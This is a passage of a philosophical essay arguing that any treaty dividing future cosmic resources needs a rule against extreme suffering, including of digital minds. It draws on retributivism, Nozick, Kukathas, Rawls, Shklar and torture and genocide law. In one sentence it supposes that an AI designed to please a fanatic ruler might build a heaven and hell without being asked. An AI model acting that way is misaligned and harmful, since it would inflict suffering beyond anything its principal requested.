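The start date is a more serious problem. People who blame conquest and unequal power are thinking mainly of the Mongols and the European colonial empires, and most of that killing happened before 1800. A list that began in 1200 might look quite different. The researchers point out that Genghis Khan seems to have believed heaven had destined him to rule, but a critic replied that his empire tolerated many religions. The researchers also argue that unequal power often brings peace because the weaker side submits, citing the years of American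 dominance from about 1990 to 2015. That is some evidence about wars between states, but it is little evidence about how rulers treat people already at their mercy.

The two explanations complement each other when applied to division proposals. Every government that controlled its own digital minds would have complete power over them, so the imbalance of power would be the same in every share, and how rulers used that power would depend on their values. Fanaticism therefore matters more here than it did on the steppe.

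A death toll is only indirect evidence of a wish to make people suffer, because a regime that kills its enemies may only want them gone. Torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng is more direct evidence. The researchers think it often went beyond what interrogation, deterrence or control required, which suggests that the torturers also wanted to punish. This is hard to confirm, because excessive torture also helps a regime terrorize people.

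### Religious and secular routes to endless punishment

An earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, argued that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, possibly including everyone who rejects their ideology. It quoted the Christian theologians Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", and Jonathan Edwards, who thought the sight of hell would make the saints happier forever. The Quran describes God renewing the burnt skin of the damned so that they keep feeling the fire.

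But believing in hell is different from wanting to build one. About 62% of American adults believe in hell, according to the Pew Research Center, several times the share of Americans in the survey who agreed that people should create one. Christianity and Islam reserve the final judgement for God, and most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the unsaved will cease to exist, and Sufi Islam puts mercy above retribution. In Hinduism and Buddhism, the torments after death are temporary.

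Religious belief would therefore lead to a man-made hell through a misreading of scripture. Some fanatics might try to make scripture come true. ISIS fought over Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there. A fanatic who ruled a galaxy might try to build the heaven and hell he had read about. An AI designed to please him might build them without being asked, so that the world matched his expectations.

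People can also want others to suffer for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. China, where most people are not religious, was among the three countries with the highest figures in the survey. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for a compassionate view of human behaviour, has described his own fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in endless agony, though he insists he would never want to act on it. A political regime could use the same impulse against traitors or class enemies. Its victims would be no better off than those of a religious regime, so a rule against only religious hells would miss part of the danger.

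### What desert permits and what it requires

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this suffering is good or just. It conflicts with the minimum rule more directly than most moral views do, because retributivists see suffering as the purpose of punishment, not a side effect.

How far the minimum rule conflicts with a belief in deserved suffering depends on whether desert permits punishment or requires it. On a permissive view, a wrongdoer has lost a protection that other people keep, so punishing him is allowed but not required. Anyone who holds this view can accept the rule without breaking a duty. On a demanding view, leaving a wrongdoer unpunished is an injustice, so a government that signs the rule is promising to commit an injustice whenever justice calls for extreme suffering. Many retributivists hold a view in between. They consider deserved suffering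 good in itself, but they could give it up for something better.

Even the demanding view leaves open who may punish. A man may deserve prison, but that doesn't give his neighbour the right to lock him in a cellar. Believers who leave damnation to God already accept this, and they could agree to the rule without changing their minds about what sinners deserve.

Retributivism also protects people, because it forbids punishing the innocent, or punishing the guilty more than they deserve. A regime that created new minds in order to torment them would violate retributivism, because those minds would have done nothing wrong. Copies of a guilty mind are harder to handle. If a murderer's uploaded mind deserves ten years in prison and his jailers make a million copies, they could impose ten million years of punishment for one murder. A retributivist who wants to prevent this must hold that copies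 made after the crime are innocent, or that all the copies share a single sentence.

### Finite wrongs and endless pain

Proportionality, the principle that a punishment should match the wrong, comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires only that worse wrongs receive worse punishments. It sets no upper limit, so a regime could make every sentence a thousand times harsher and still satisfy it. The strong form compares the punishment with the wrong itself.

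Let H be the harm someone has done, measured in years of suffering, and let c be the number of times over that a wrongdoer may deserve to repay it. If each year of punishment is p times as bad as a year of the original harm, a sentence of T years is proportionate only if

pT ≤ cH

so the longest proportionate sentence is cH/p.

Suppose a dictator killed 20 million people, and each victim suffered a year of torment and lost another 50 years of life. If a lost year counts the same as a year of torment, H is 1.02 billion years. With c and p both equal to 1, the dictator deserves about a billion years of punishment. Raising c to 1,000 extends this to about a trillion years. Any finite multiplier gives a finite punishment, so no finite wrong can deserve unbearable pain forever.

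The same calculation shows that proportionality alone gives little protection. It rules out an eternal hell but allows a billion years of torture for the worst offenders. Many retributivists avoid this result by also holding that there are things nobody may do to a human being, whatever that person has done. This separate limit is based on respect for persons rather than desert, and it is close to a minimum rule.

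The oldest reply from defenders of eternal punishment is that sin offends an infinitely great God and is therefore infinitely serious. This reply works only for people who accept the theology, and it doesn't easily explain why a massacre is worse than a lie if both are infinitely bad. It also gives human governments no authority to impose such punishment, since the offended party is God.

Another reply is that the damned keep sinning and so keep earning new punishment. This makes sense only if they are free to stop. The operator of a digital hell would control everything about the victims' surroundings and possibly their minds, and could keep them too angry or confused to repent. The operator would then share the blame for every new sin.

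The best case for endless punishment is one where the wrong is itself endless. If someone sets up a hell that runs forever, H has no limit, so the formula sets no limit on what its creator deserves. This result is uncomfortable for a fanatical retributivist, because building an eternal hell to punish finite wrongs is about the only act that could make someone deserve endless punishment.

### Doubts about desert

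The researchers who ran the survey reject retributivism altogether. They think it is cruel, and they do not believe in the kind of free will that would make anyone ultimately deserving. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso defend a similar position. They argue that people's actions ultimately result from causes outside their control, such as genes, upbringing and luck, so nobody can deserve to suffer for them. They say a society may still detain dangerous people, much as it quarantines carriers of a disease, but may not hurt them more than safety requires.

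Compatibilists reply that responsibility does not require this ultimate kind of control. They hold that someone who understands reasons and can act on them is responsible for what he does, wherever his character came from. This dispute is very old and unlikely to end soon.

Doubt about free will is a reason for restraint, even without proof that free will doesn't exist. Courts demand a high standard of evidence before they impose a serious punishment. Someone who is 90% confident that people can deserve to suffer should see a 10% chance that any purely retributive punishment is undeserved, and a longer sentence makes the possible mistake worse. This argument should trouble thoughtful retributivists, but it won't trouble fanatics, who have no doubts. Many people who don't want to torture anyone would also refuse to sign a founding charter that depended on rejecting free will.

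### A ceiling, an exception or an outright ban

One compromise would let each actor punish as it liked within its own share, up to a ceiling on severity and length. Retributivists already accept limits on punishment, so this may seem the easiest rule to agree on, but the drafters would still have to say how to measure length. The philosopher Rebecca Roache has explored how technology could extend a sentence, for example by prolonging a prisoner's life or speeding up an uploaded mind. At a million times normal speed, an uploaded mind would experience a thousand years in less than nine hours. The ceiling would therefore have to apply to experienced time, because a limit in calendar years would not prevent such a sentence.

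A ceiling on each prisoner's suffering also doesn't limit the number of prisoners. Suppose a regime held the 19 quadrillion minds that a billionth of the Sun's output could run, and tormented each of them for only ten years. The total would be 190 quadrillion years of suffering, about 20,000 times as much as if every human ever born had suffered at every moment of an 80-year life. Regimes that treat disbelief as a crime would have no shortage of offenders. A ceiling would solve this problem only if it were low enough to exclude extreme suffering altogether, which would make it the same as the minimum rule.

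Another compromise is an exception for lawful punishment, like the one for "lawful sanctions" in the United Nations convention against torture. This would work badly for sovereign shares, because a fanatical government writes its own laws. It could make apostasy a crime, set the penalty at a million years and still comply with the rule. Outside judges could decide which punishments counted as lawful, but they would need a standard for what no law may authorise, which is what the minimum rule is meant to provide. Ordinary punishments such as prison and fines need no exception, since the rule covers only what is "extreme".

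That leaves an outright ban, which retributivists would have to accept. Those who hold the permissive view would lose nothing of moral value. Those who count deserved suffering as one good among others would lose some of that good, though they could still imprison offenders, take their property and condemn them publicly. A ban would also protect retributivists, because an exception for the deserving would let every rival government decide who deserves to suffer. Religious fanatics, communists and extreme nationalists tend to regard one another as enemies, so each group could expect a rival to decide that its followers deserve to suffer.

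The ban is hardest to accept for people who believe they have a duty to inflict extreme suffering themselves. However it is worded, complying means committing what they regard as an injustice, so some may refuse to sign or demand something in return. But they are right only if people can deserve such suffering, these particular people do, and the duty to inflict it falls on them rather than on God or nobody. If they are wrong about any of these, the victims suffer for nothing, whereas if the ban is wrong, some guilty people escape with ordinary imprisonment. The first mistake is so much worse that the ban is the best of the three options, even for someone who thinks retributivism is probably true.

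## Philosophical arguments about what self-governing communities must be forbidden

A ban on extreme suffering limits what a group may do in its own share. Philosophers disagree about how far outsiders may limit self-governing communities, and some think it is enough that people can leave. A right to leave would be an attractive substitute for a ban because nobody would have to define cruelty. It gives some protection to people on Earth, but much less to beings whom a government has created for its own purposes.

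### Communities that people can leave

The best-known plan of this kind is the "framework for utopia" that the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick doubted that any one community could suit people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra. He proposed many communities, which people could join if admitted and leave when they liked. Each could be as strict as it wished. A commune, for instance, could require members to share their earnings equally or leave. A central authority would stop communities from invading each other, settle disputes between them and enforce the right to leave.

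Nozick supports the plan with a thought experiment. You imagine a world to live in, including its inhabitants, and each inhabitant may stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, where everyone has the same right. A world in which you are an absolute monarch who exploits everyone else would not last, because the others could move to the same world without you. A world is stable only if no smaller group of its members would all be better off in a world of their own. Worlds also compete for members much as firms compete for workers, so each person should receive about as much as they contribute. The right to leave therefore seems to prevent exploitation without a rule against it.

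The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, free-marketeers and dieters who want to live away from doughnuts settle their own islands. A central government called UniGov stops the colonies from making war, harming each other through pollution or sending media where it is unwanted.

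UniGov's most important job is to make sure people can leave their communities. If the daughter of Christian settlers turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to another island. If her community tries to stop her, UniGov burns the community's city. Alexander recognises that young children may not know they can leave, so UniGov also regulates child-rearing and sends every child a teacher who describes the other islands.

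UniGov has no general rule against cruelty to adults, who can leave instead. Nozick's framework is stricter, because he assumes that everyone has rights that others may not violate without consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he kept a similar minimum in his last book, holding that a society may force its members to respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference) and nothing more. But people can waive such rights, and in 1974 he thought a free system would even let someone sell himself into slavery.

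### The dispute over illiberal communities

Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes a range of liberal views on how much a minority community may do to its own members. Michael Oakeshott and John Gray would leave a community alone if it met basic standards of civility, which rule out murder and incitement against outsiders. Chandran Kukathas would also require it to let dissenters leave. Will Kymlicka would go further and require it to respect basic liberties and treat the sexes equally.

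In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas bases his view on freedom of conscience. He argues that people find it agonising to act against their conscience, and that forcing different groups into a common culture leads to violence. Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary, but Kukathas unusually considers them sufficient. Kukathas gives the example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little beyond his own area and may be unable to evaluate his beliefs, but who has friends, a family, skills he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that the fisherman may have an interest in being shielded from challenges to his worldview.

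In a 1997 essay, Kukathas accepted that this position would tolerate communities that left children illiterate, denied them medical care or inflicted cruel punishments. He fears a central power strong enough to correct such abuses more than the abuses themselves, and he distrusts even Nozick's minimal state. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a blog post on that disagreement, reports his worry that the state's taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus. Kukathas concludes that anarchy would protect the framework better than a minimal state would.

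Critics reply that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Susan Moller Okin pointed out that girls in patriarchal communities tend to get less schooling, marry young and learn from infancy that they belong where they are. Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), distinguished the hardships of leaving that nobody can remove, such as losing the fellowship of believers, from those that a community imposes. The state can intervene in the latter, for example when a community sends a member away with nothing after decades of unpaid work.

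Norton has more sympathy for Kukathas but shares some of these doubts. He thinks exit is a real option only if everyone has an education and some way to make a living elsewhere, and that the state should step in when parents refuse medical care for a child. Kukathas is right that states have often intervened badly, but Norton sees this as a reason to intervene cautiously rather than never.

Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* places William Galston among the liberals who favour toleration over autonomy. As a compromise, Galston would let communities live as they like provided that the state protects human life, the normal development of children's basic capacities, and enough education for children to take part in the wider society. He also says that people are free to leave a community only if they know of alternatives, can assess them, have not been brainwashed and could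 manage in another way of life.

Kukathas's warning about central power applies in space too, but his case for toleration applies only in part. That case is plausible for the fisherman because so much in his life is good. A prisoner in a digital hell has no comfort, friends or work to be proud of, and a regime that torments him for unbelief does not respect his conscience.

### Exit for beings created inside a share

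In Nozick's thought experiment, you create the inhabitants of your world. He saw that you could therefore imagine people who want above all to live in exactly that world, even as "abject slaves". They would never leave, whatever another world offered them. Nozick rules this out by stipulating that nobody may imagine a world whose inhabitants logically must want most to live there, or give them a history knowing that it will cause them to want this.

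A stipulation was enough in Nozick's model because real people can't create their neighbours to order. Nozick lists this as the first difference between the model and the actual world. Digital minds would remove that difference, so a government could do what he had excluded by stipulation, and only an enforceable law would stop it.

The problem is easier to see with a simple condition. A being will choose to leave if

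O − c > S

where O is how good it expects life elsewhere to be, S is how good it thinks its present life is, and c is the cost of leaving. Governments have to treat their subjects reasonably well if they want to keep them, but this pressure weakens as c rises or O falls. An ordinary tyranny can raise c with border guards and lower O with propaganda. A government that designs its subjects can set all three terms.

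Some created beings would be unable to leave. A digital mind running on a regime's computers could escape only if someone transmitted it to another share and that share's government agreed to run it. Transmission also makes a copy, so the original would remain behind and suffer unless it stopped running. A mind running much faster than a human brain could experience centuries of suffering before an embassy answered the next morning.

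Other beings would not know that there was anywhere to go. Alexander's visiting teachers are a sensible answer for human children, but to tell digital minds about other places, UniGov would need access to every computer in every share and would have to reach each new mind before anyone hurt it. That knowledge might not be enough. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a blog post about isolated communities, argues that badly educated children would be both ignorant of life outside and unprepared for it. A mind built for a single environment might be even less prepared.

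Beings designed to accept their treatment are the hardest case. The contented servants that Forethought imagines would not want to leave, so anyone who thinks slavery is wrong even for them needs a separate rule against it. A mind built to endorse its own torment would not want to leave either. A regime might claim that the mind's suffering was voluntary and that the universal law therefore did not cover it.

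Nozick's restriction suggests how to close the loophole. A court could disregard a victim's consent if the person relying on it designed the victim knowing that the victim would consent. Consent shaped by an ordinary upbringing would still count, because parents influence what their children want but cannot know how they will turn out, as the settlers with the atheist daughter discovered. The rule is also compatible with very permissive views of consent. Cohen, in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*, argues that a liberal state should let people choose to become slaves, or to be lobotomised or killed, but he is defending autonomous choices, and a choice that a jailer built into his prisoner is not autonomous.

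Even allowing every victim to leave would not stop the cruelty. A tyranny on Earth weakens when its subjects leave, but a regime that can create minds at will could replace each one that escaped. Rescuers would shorten individual victims' suffering, but the regime could keep the same number in torment.

The exit right is also the more intrusive safeguard. To make it work, outsiders would have to inspect every share, inform its inhabitants, and transport and house those who leave. A minimum rule would need inspectors too, but a group that did not torment its members could educate and govern them as it liked. Groups that value their independence may therefore find the minimum rule easier to accept than an effective exit right.

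### Grounds for a minimum

The political theorist Judith Shklar offered a reason for a rule against cruelty that does not depend on agreement about the good life. Her essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) starts from cruelty, which she considered the worst thing people do to one another, and the fear it creates. By cruelty she meant, roughly, that the strong deliberately hurt the weak to get something they want. Her argument suits proposals to divide resources, because people would divide them precisely when they could not agree on what is best. It also directs attention to unequal power, and a ruler who runs his subjects' minds on his own computers would have more power over them than any past ruler had.

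Shklar acknowledged that putting cruelty first was not neutral. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984) she observed that cruelty is not among the seven deadly sins, and that revealed religion regards sin mainly as an offence against God. A fanatic who thinks blasphemy is worse than torture may understand her argument and still reject its starting point. Her argument can help unite everyone else behind a minimum rule, but it probably won't persuade the people the rule is most needed to restrain.

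John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) is a closer parallel to a division proposal, because it asks what liberal societies should tolerate in other countries. Rawls would have them treat a "decent" people as an equal even if it had a state religion and did not give its members equal political rights. But every government must respect a short list of human rights, which includes the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, and protection from torture and genocide. A government that violates these rights loses its claim to be left alone, and in grave cases others may intervene by force.

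Rawls considered a society like that of the Aztecs, which threatens no law-abiding neighbour but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He thought other societies should make clear to it that it can't take part in international cooperation while it does this. That would put pressure on a state that needs trade, but a fanatical regime with a million galaxies might need nothing from anyone. Rawls was also writing about human beings, so extending his limit to animals and digital minds requires the further claim that the capacity to suffer is what matters.

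The victims' lack of consent gives another reason for a minimum rule. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, argues that it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent for the sake of a pure benefit to someone else, meaning one that adds something good without reducing anything bad. If an injured person needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, a driver may be justified in speeding to the hospital and slightly endangering pedestrians. The driver would not be justified in taking the same risk to make someone's pleasure more intense.

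This argument condemns a fanatic who creates minds to torment them, but it also counts against peaceful groups that sign a division without a minimum rule against cruelty. They would gain galaxies, while the risk would fall on beings who do not exist yet and have no say. Knutsson considers it worse to impose a risk when those who decide also benefit. The signatories could reply that they are preventing a war, not just benefiting themselves. That is a good reply if the fanatics would rather fight than accept the rule. If the fanatics would have signed anyway, leaving the rule out gains nothing that could justify the risk.

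If lack of consent is an absolute bar, the consent argument might forbid having children and settling space at all. Every child is exposed to some risk of extreme suffering without having agreed to it, and Knutsson even gives a new person's happiness as a possible example of a pure benefit. He treats lack of consent as an objection that a good enough reason can outweigh. This weaker version still supports a minimum rule, because a regime that intends its victims to suffer extremely makes that suffering nearly certain, and the satisfaction of the people who run it is a very poor reason for imposing it.

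### Who decides, and how bans grow

If a central authority can forbid what is intolerable, someone has to decide what counts as intolerable. Alexander explains the danger by comparing a strict harm principle, which lets governments prevent only violence and theft, with a loose one, which also lets them prevent indirect harm to society. Under the loose principle, opponents of gay marriage can claim that it spreads disease, and opponents of private schools can claim that religious schools produce hate crimes. Every group has a motive to describe whatever it dislikes as a harm, and the arguments never end.

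Nozick faced the same problem. He asked whether the voters of a village may ban nudity on its public streets because it offends them, and whether they may also ban mixed-race couples from holding hands there. If they may require clothing, he asked, why not a badge showing that the wearer has given enough to charity? He admitted that he had no clear answer to these questions.

A ban on extreme suffering could grow in the same way. Suppose most people had stopped ageing, but one community still chose to grow old and die naturally. The majority might come to see a slow death at 85 as extreme suffering that the community's children had never agreed to, and forbid it. That would abolish much of the ordinary human life that the stratified scheme sets out to protect near Earth. The majority could go on to ban circumcision, religious fasting by children and childbirth without pain relief. Ideas of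 what counts as extreme change as life becomes more comfortable. British schools, for example, routinely beat children within living memory. The majority could therefore keep extending the ban without any malice.

Extending a ban on cruelty would sometimes improve it. Lawmakers in 1700 might have written a ban that left out slaves, and today's lawmakers might leave out beings whose suffering they fail to recognise. A rule that could never be extended would preserve such mistakes. One way to prevent this without letting the rule expand too far would be to make it fairly easy to add new kinds of victims, but require very broad agreement, including from the groups affected, to add milder kinds of suffering.

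The objection about who decides also applies to having no rule, because then each ruler decides what is tolerable in his own share, and a torturer would judge his own case. A common judge would make mistakes but would at least not be the accused. Fanatics might still capture the central authority and use its powers everywhere, as Kukathas worries. The best protection against that is to give it few powers, and enforcing a short, narrow minimum rule requires fewer powers than enforcing a long list of forbidden practices.

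### A rule that also protects fanatics

The drafters of the universal law would add a prohibition to the list to protect fanatics from acts such as gratuitously burning holy books, unless there are very strong reasons for those acts. If a fanatic has to give up something he cares about intensely because others find it abhorrent, he can fairly ask them to give up something for him.

He can also point out that people near Earth object to torture in galaxies they will never see, so they can't dismiss his objection to the burning of a scripture just because he will never see it happen.

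The two cases differ because torture has a victim and a book cannot suffer. Nozick observes that someone made miserable by knowing that nonconformists exist has not been harmed by them. The same is true of people upset to learn of torture far away, but the ban on torture protects the person being tortured, who suffers whether or not anyone else finds out. Many believers would say that God is the victim in the case of the book, so this distinction is not neutral between worldviews. But members of every group can suffer and have reason to want protection, whereas the groups will never agree on which books are holy.

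Taken literally, the reciprocal version would also contradict the minimum rule. Some fanatics find it extremely bad that heretics go unpunished. A law that gave their view the same weight as other people's horror of torture would have to permit the punishment it was written to prevent.

Even without that contradiction, it could forbid a great deal. Suppose that each of n groups may veto a fraction p of all activities, and that their vetoes are independent of one another. The fraction that remains permitted is

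(1 − p)ⁿ

If each group independently vetoed 5% of activities, 20 groups would leave about 36% permitted, and 100 groups would leave about 0.6%. Real objections overlap more than this assumes, so the actual loss would be smaller. But if being horrified gave a group a veto, groups would have a reason to be horrified more often.

The word "gratuitously" makes the proposal more workable. If the proposal forbids only acts whose sole purpose is to offend, people could still leave a religion, criticise its scriptures or live in ways that its followers condemn. This small concession might persuade some hostile groups to sign. UniGov's rule against unwanted media would already prevent most provocations, since few people would be offended by a book burned in another galaxy if nobody sent them images of it. If believers object to the burning itself, governments could exchange specific promises, such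 as to leave one another's sacred texts and sites alone.

Those promises would work better in separate treaties than in the minimum rule. Governments could then bargain over them, change them or break them without putting the ban on torture in doubt. The promises also need different exceptions. An exception for "very strong reasons" is sensible in a promise not to burn a book, but fanatics would use it to get around a ban on torture, because they believe their own reasons are very strong.

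## Legal definitions of cruelty by intent and by outcome

Small differences in the wording of a ban on cruelty determine which victims it protects. An intent-based definition covers only suffering that someone aims to cause, while an outcome-based definition covers any suffering above a threshold, whatever anyone intended. The proposed universal law is intent-based, because it covers only suffering that someone inflicts "deliberately". Courts have long experience with both kinds of definition, and anyone drafting a minimum rule can learn from the cases those definitions failed to cover.

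### The treaty definition of torture

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a person for a certain kind of purpose. A public official must have some part in it, and pain that comes only from lawful sanctions does not count.

The requirement of intention excludes accidents and most neglect, so a guard who forgets to feed a prisoner has not tortured him. The requirement of purpose narrows the definition further. The article's examples are getting information or a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion, and discrimination of any kind. The words "such purposes as" leave the list open, but lawyers often read them as covering only purposes similar to the examples. On that reading, the definition might not cover a sadistic jailer who hurts a prisoner purely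 for fun. It would cover fanatics more clearly, since they usually want to punish a group they hate.

An official's "consent or acquiescence" is enough involvement, so a government that knowingly tolerates a private torture chamber is responsible for it. The universal law leaves unclear whether such a government would be responsible. But under a scheme that gave every person a share, a private owner of galaxies might not be an official of anything. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, avoids this problem because its definition, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Definitions of torture*, requires only that the victim be in the custody or under the control of the accused. That wording suits digital minds, because whoever runs them controls them completely.

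Like the torture convention, the Rome Statute excludes lawful sanctions from its definition of torture. Both definitions also cover only harm to a "person", so a charter that copied their wording would leave out animals and perhaps digital minds.

Article 16 of the United Nations convention against torture requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. As with torture, an official must be involved, but the article does not mention intention or purpose, so it can cover squalid prisons. The convention attaches fewer specific duties to this treatment than to torture. Article 2(2) says that no war or other emergency can justify torture. It does not mention lesser ill-treatment, although the committee that monitors the convention considers the ban on that equally absolute. A charter could copy this design by banning the worst conduct absolutely and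 imposing a lighter duty to prevent the rest.

### Proof of intent in the Bosnian genocide case

Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide requires two kinds of intent. The perpetrator must intend to commit one of the listed acts, such as killing members of a group or causing them serious bodily or mental harm. The perpetrator must also intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such".

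The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, applied this definition of genocide when Bosnia sued Serbia over the war of the 1990s. The ICJ (2007) held that choosing victims because they belong to a group is not enough to make a crime genocide. Driving a group out of a region is not necessarily genocide either, because removing a group differs from destroying it.

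The court also required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so serious. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Bosnia proved massive killings in many places, mostly of Bosnian Muslims, and systematic beatings, rape and torture in detention camps. But the judges found an intent to destroy the group only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 men in July 1995. Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities across the country proved the intent, but the judges answered that a pattern is proof only if it could point to nothing other than that intent.

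A cruel regime could nearly always meet that test by offering another explanation, such as deterrence or research. It would also hold most of the evidence. Serbia refused to produce the full text of certain documents, and the court denied Bosnia's requests for unedited copies. A government that ran its victims on its own computers could hide far more than Serbia did.

Palassis (2017) reports that the court found Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken its obligations to prevent genocide and to cooperate with the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A government can therefore be held responsible for failing to prevent genocide even when nobody can prove that the government itself intended it. Someone's genocidal intent must still be proved, because the duty to prevent is breached only if genocide takes place.

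The ICJ ruled that it could hold a state responsible even if no court had convicted an individual, because accused leaders may still control the police and the courts. This rule would be valuable in a charter for sovereign shares.

The genocide definition itself would be a poor model. A regime that keeps its enemies alive to torment them is not trying to destroy them. The definition also omits political groups, and the judges held that a group must have positive characteristics, so "non-Serbs" did not qualify. A fanatic's "unbelievers" might fail the same test. Minds newly created by a regime to serve as victims might not belong to any group the convention protects.

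### Rules that look to results

The law of war limits weapons partly by their effects on people. The English version of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which sounds like a test of the designer's intent. The authoritative French text referred to arms that were apt to cause such suffering, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adopted the phrase "of a nature to cause" in English. In 1996 the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as suffering beyond what is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military objective. An army may therefore use a weapon that inflicts terrible wounds if no less harmful weapon would achieve the objective.

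Animal welfare statutes use a similar test. England's Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if the person knew, or should have known, that his conduct was likely to do so. A court considers whether he could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether he had a legitimate purpose, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. An owner who never noticed that his dog was starving can be guilty. But whether suffering is necessary depends on which purposes count as legitimate, and the law counts producing cheap meat as one. If an actor who controlled a share of future resources counted vengeance as legitimate, he could describe a great deal of suffering as necessary.

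The European Convention on Human Rights comes closer to a test of severity alone. Its Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception, but treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to fall under the ban. That level depends on the treatment's duration and effects, and sometimes on the victim's age, sex and health. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains that a state can violate the article without meaning to humiliate anyone. In one such case, British authorities detained a severely disabled woman in conditions that left her dangerously cold, with a bed she could not use safely. The court does not look only at outcomes, however, since injuries that result merely from chance or negligence do not count as "treatment".

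Judges have found it hard to draw the line between levels of severity. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered five interrogation techniques that the police had used on fourteen people in Northern Ireland: hooding, forced standing against a wall, constant noise, deprivation of sleep, and deprivation of food and drink. Together they caused intense suffering and acute psychiatric disturbances. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, called this torture, and the British government did not contest that before the court. The judges instead called it inhuman and degrading treatment, because they found the suffering not intense or cruel enough for torture. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *Ireland v. The United Kingdom* records that the court refused to revise the judgment in 2018.

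Britain had broken Article 3 whether the five techniques were called torture or inhuman treatment, because the article forbids both. The distinction would matter a great deal under a minimum rule that covers only "extreme" suffering. If "extreme" meant what "torture" meant to those judges, every actor could use the five techniques within its share.

The European Court of Human Rights later became stricter. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), French police had beaten a suspect over several days until bruises covered almost all of his body, urinated on him, and threatened him with a blowlamp. France argued that this was not torture, but the court decided that it was. It added that acts it had once called inhuman might count as torture in future, because the standards people expect keep rising.

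Some judges think this process has gone too far. In *Bouyid v Belgium*, Mavronicola discusses a 2015 case in which police slapped two people in custody, one of them a minor, once each. The majority found degrading treatment. Three judges dissented, warning that the decision made the minimum level of severity meaningless for police violence. A post on Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog about the court, connects their reasoning with current calls to "modernise" the article by narrowing it. A charter meant to last for millions of years would face the same pressures to broaden or narrow its definition of cruelty, so it should describe the threshold with worked examples as well as an adjective.

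European judges also have a good way to handle hidden evidence. If someone enters police custody healthy and leaves injured, the state must give a plausible explanation or face a finding against it. A digital mind is always in its operator's custody, so a charter could likewise require operators to explain any sign of extreme suffering, which would make secrecy much less useful to them.

### Four candidate rules

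These laws suggest four ways to write a minimum rule:

- The aim rule forbids extreme suffering that an actor causes as an end in itself or as a means to something else.
- The foresight rule forbids extreme suffering that an actor believes its conduct is nearly certain to cause.
- The avoidability rule forbids extreme suffering that an actor knew or should have known about and could have prevented cheaply.
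- The threshold rule forbids any extreme suffering in an actor's share, whatever its cause.

Four cases, all involving extreme suffering, help to compare definitions by intent and by outcome. A sadist torments simulated people because he enjoys it. A company runs digital workers who suffer as a by-product of the process that makes them productive, and its managers know this. A historian simulates the Black Death in so much detail that the villagers really feel it, a possibility he never considered. An ascetic fasts and whips himself, and can stop whenever he likes.

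| Case | Aim rule | Foresight rule | Avoidability rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist's simulated victims | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless his lost enjoyment counts as a cost | Forbidden |
| Digital workforce | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if relief is cheap | Forbidden |
| Careless historical simulation | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if he should have known and prevention was cheap | Forbidden |
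| Ascetic, if consent is irrelevant | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ascetic, if the rule covers only involuntary suffering | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The aim rule prohibits very little harmless conduct, so it is the easiest to sign. Without the words "as a means", a fanatic could escape the rule by saying that he wanted justice or obedience and that the pain was only his method. Those words also prohibit some conduct that many people defend, such as causing animals severe pain to test a painkiller. The rule's main weakness is that it does not cover the suffering of the workforce, however many workers there are and however well the managers understand what they are doing. A regime that wanted certain people to suffer could put them to work and claim to care only about output.

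The foresight rule closes that gap and is easier to prove. A prosecutor would need to show that the managers had read the reports of suffering, but not why they carried on. But a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg when no anaesthetic is available would also be guilty under the rule, so it needs an exception for suffering that spares the same being something worse. The rule also gives people a reason to avoid learning about the suffering they cause.

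Large populations create another difficulty. If each of n people independently has a probability p of suffering extremely, the probability that at least one of them will is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

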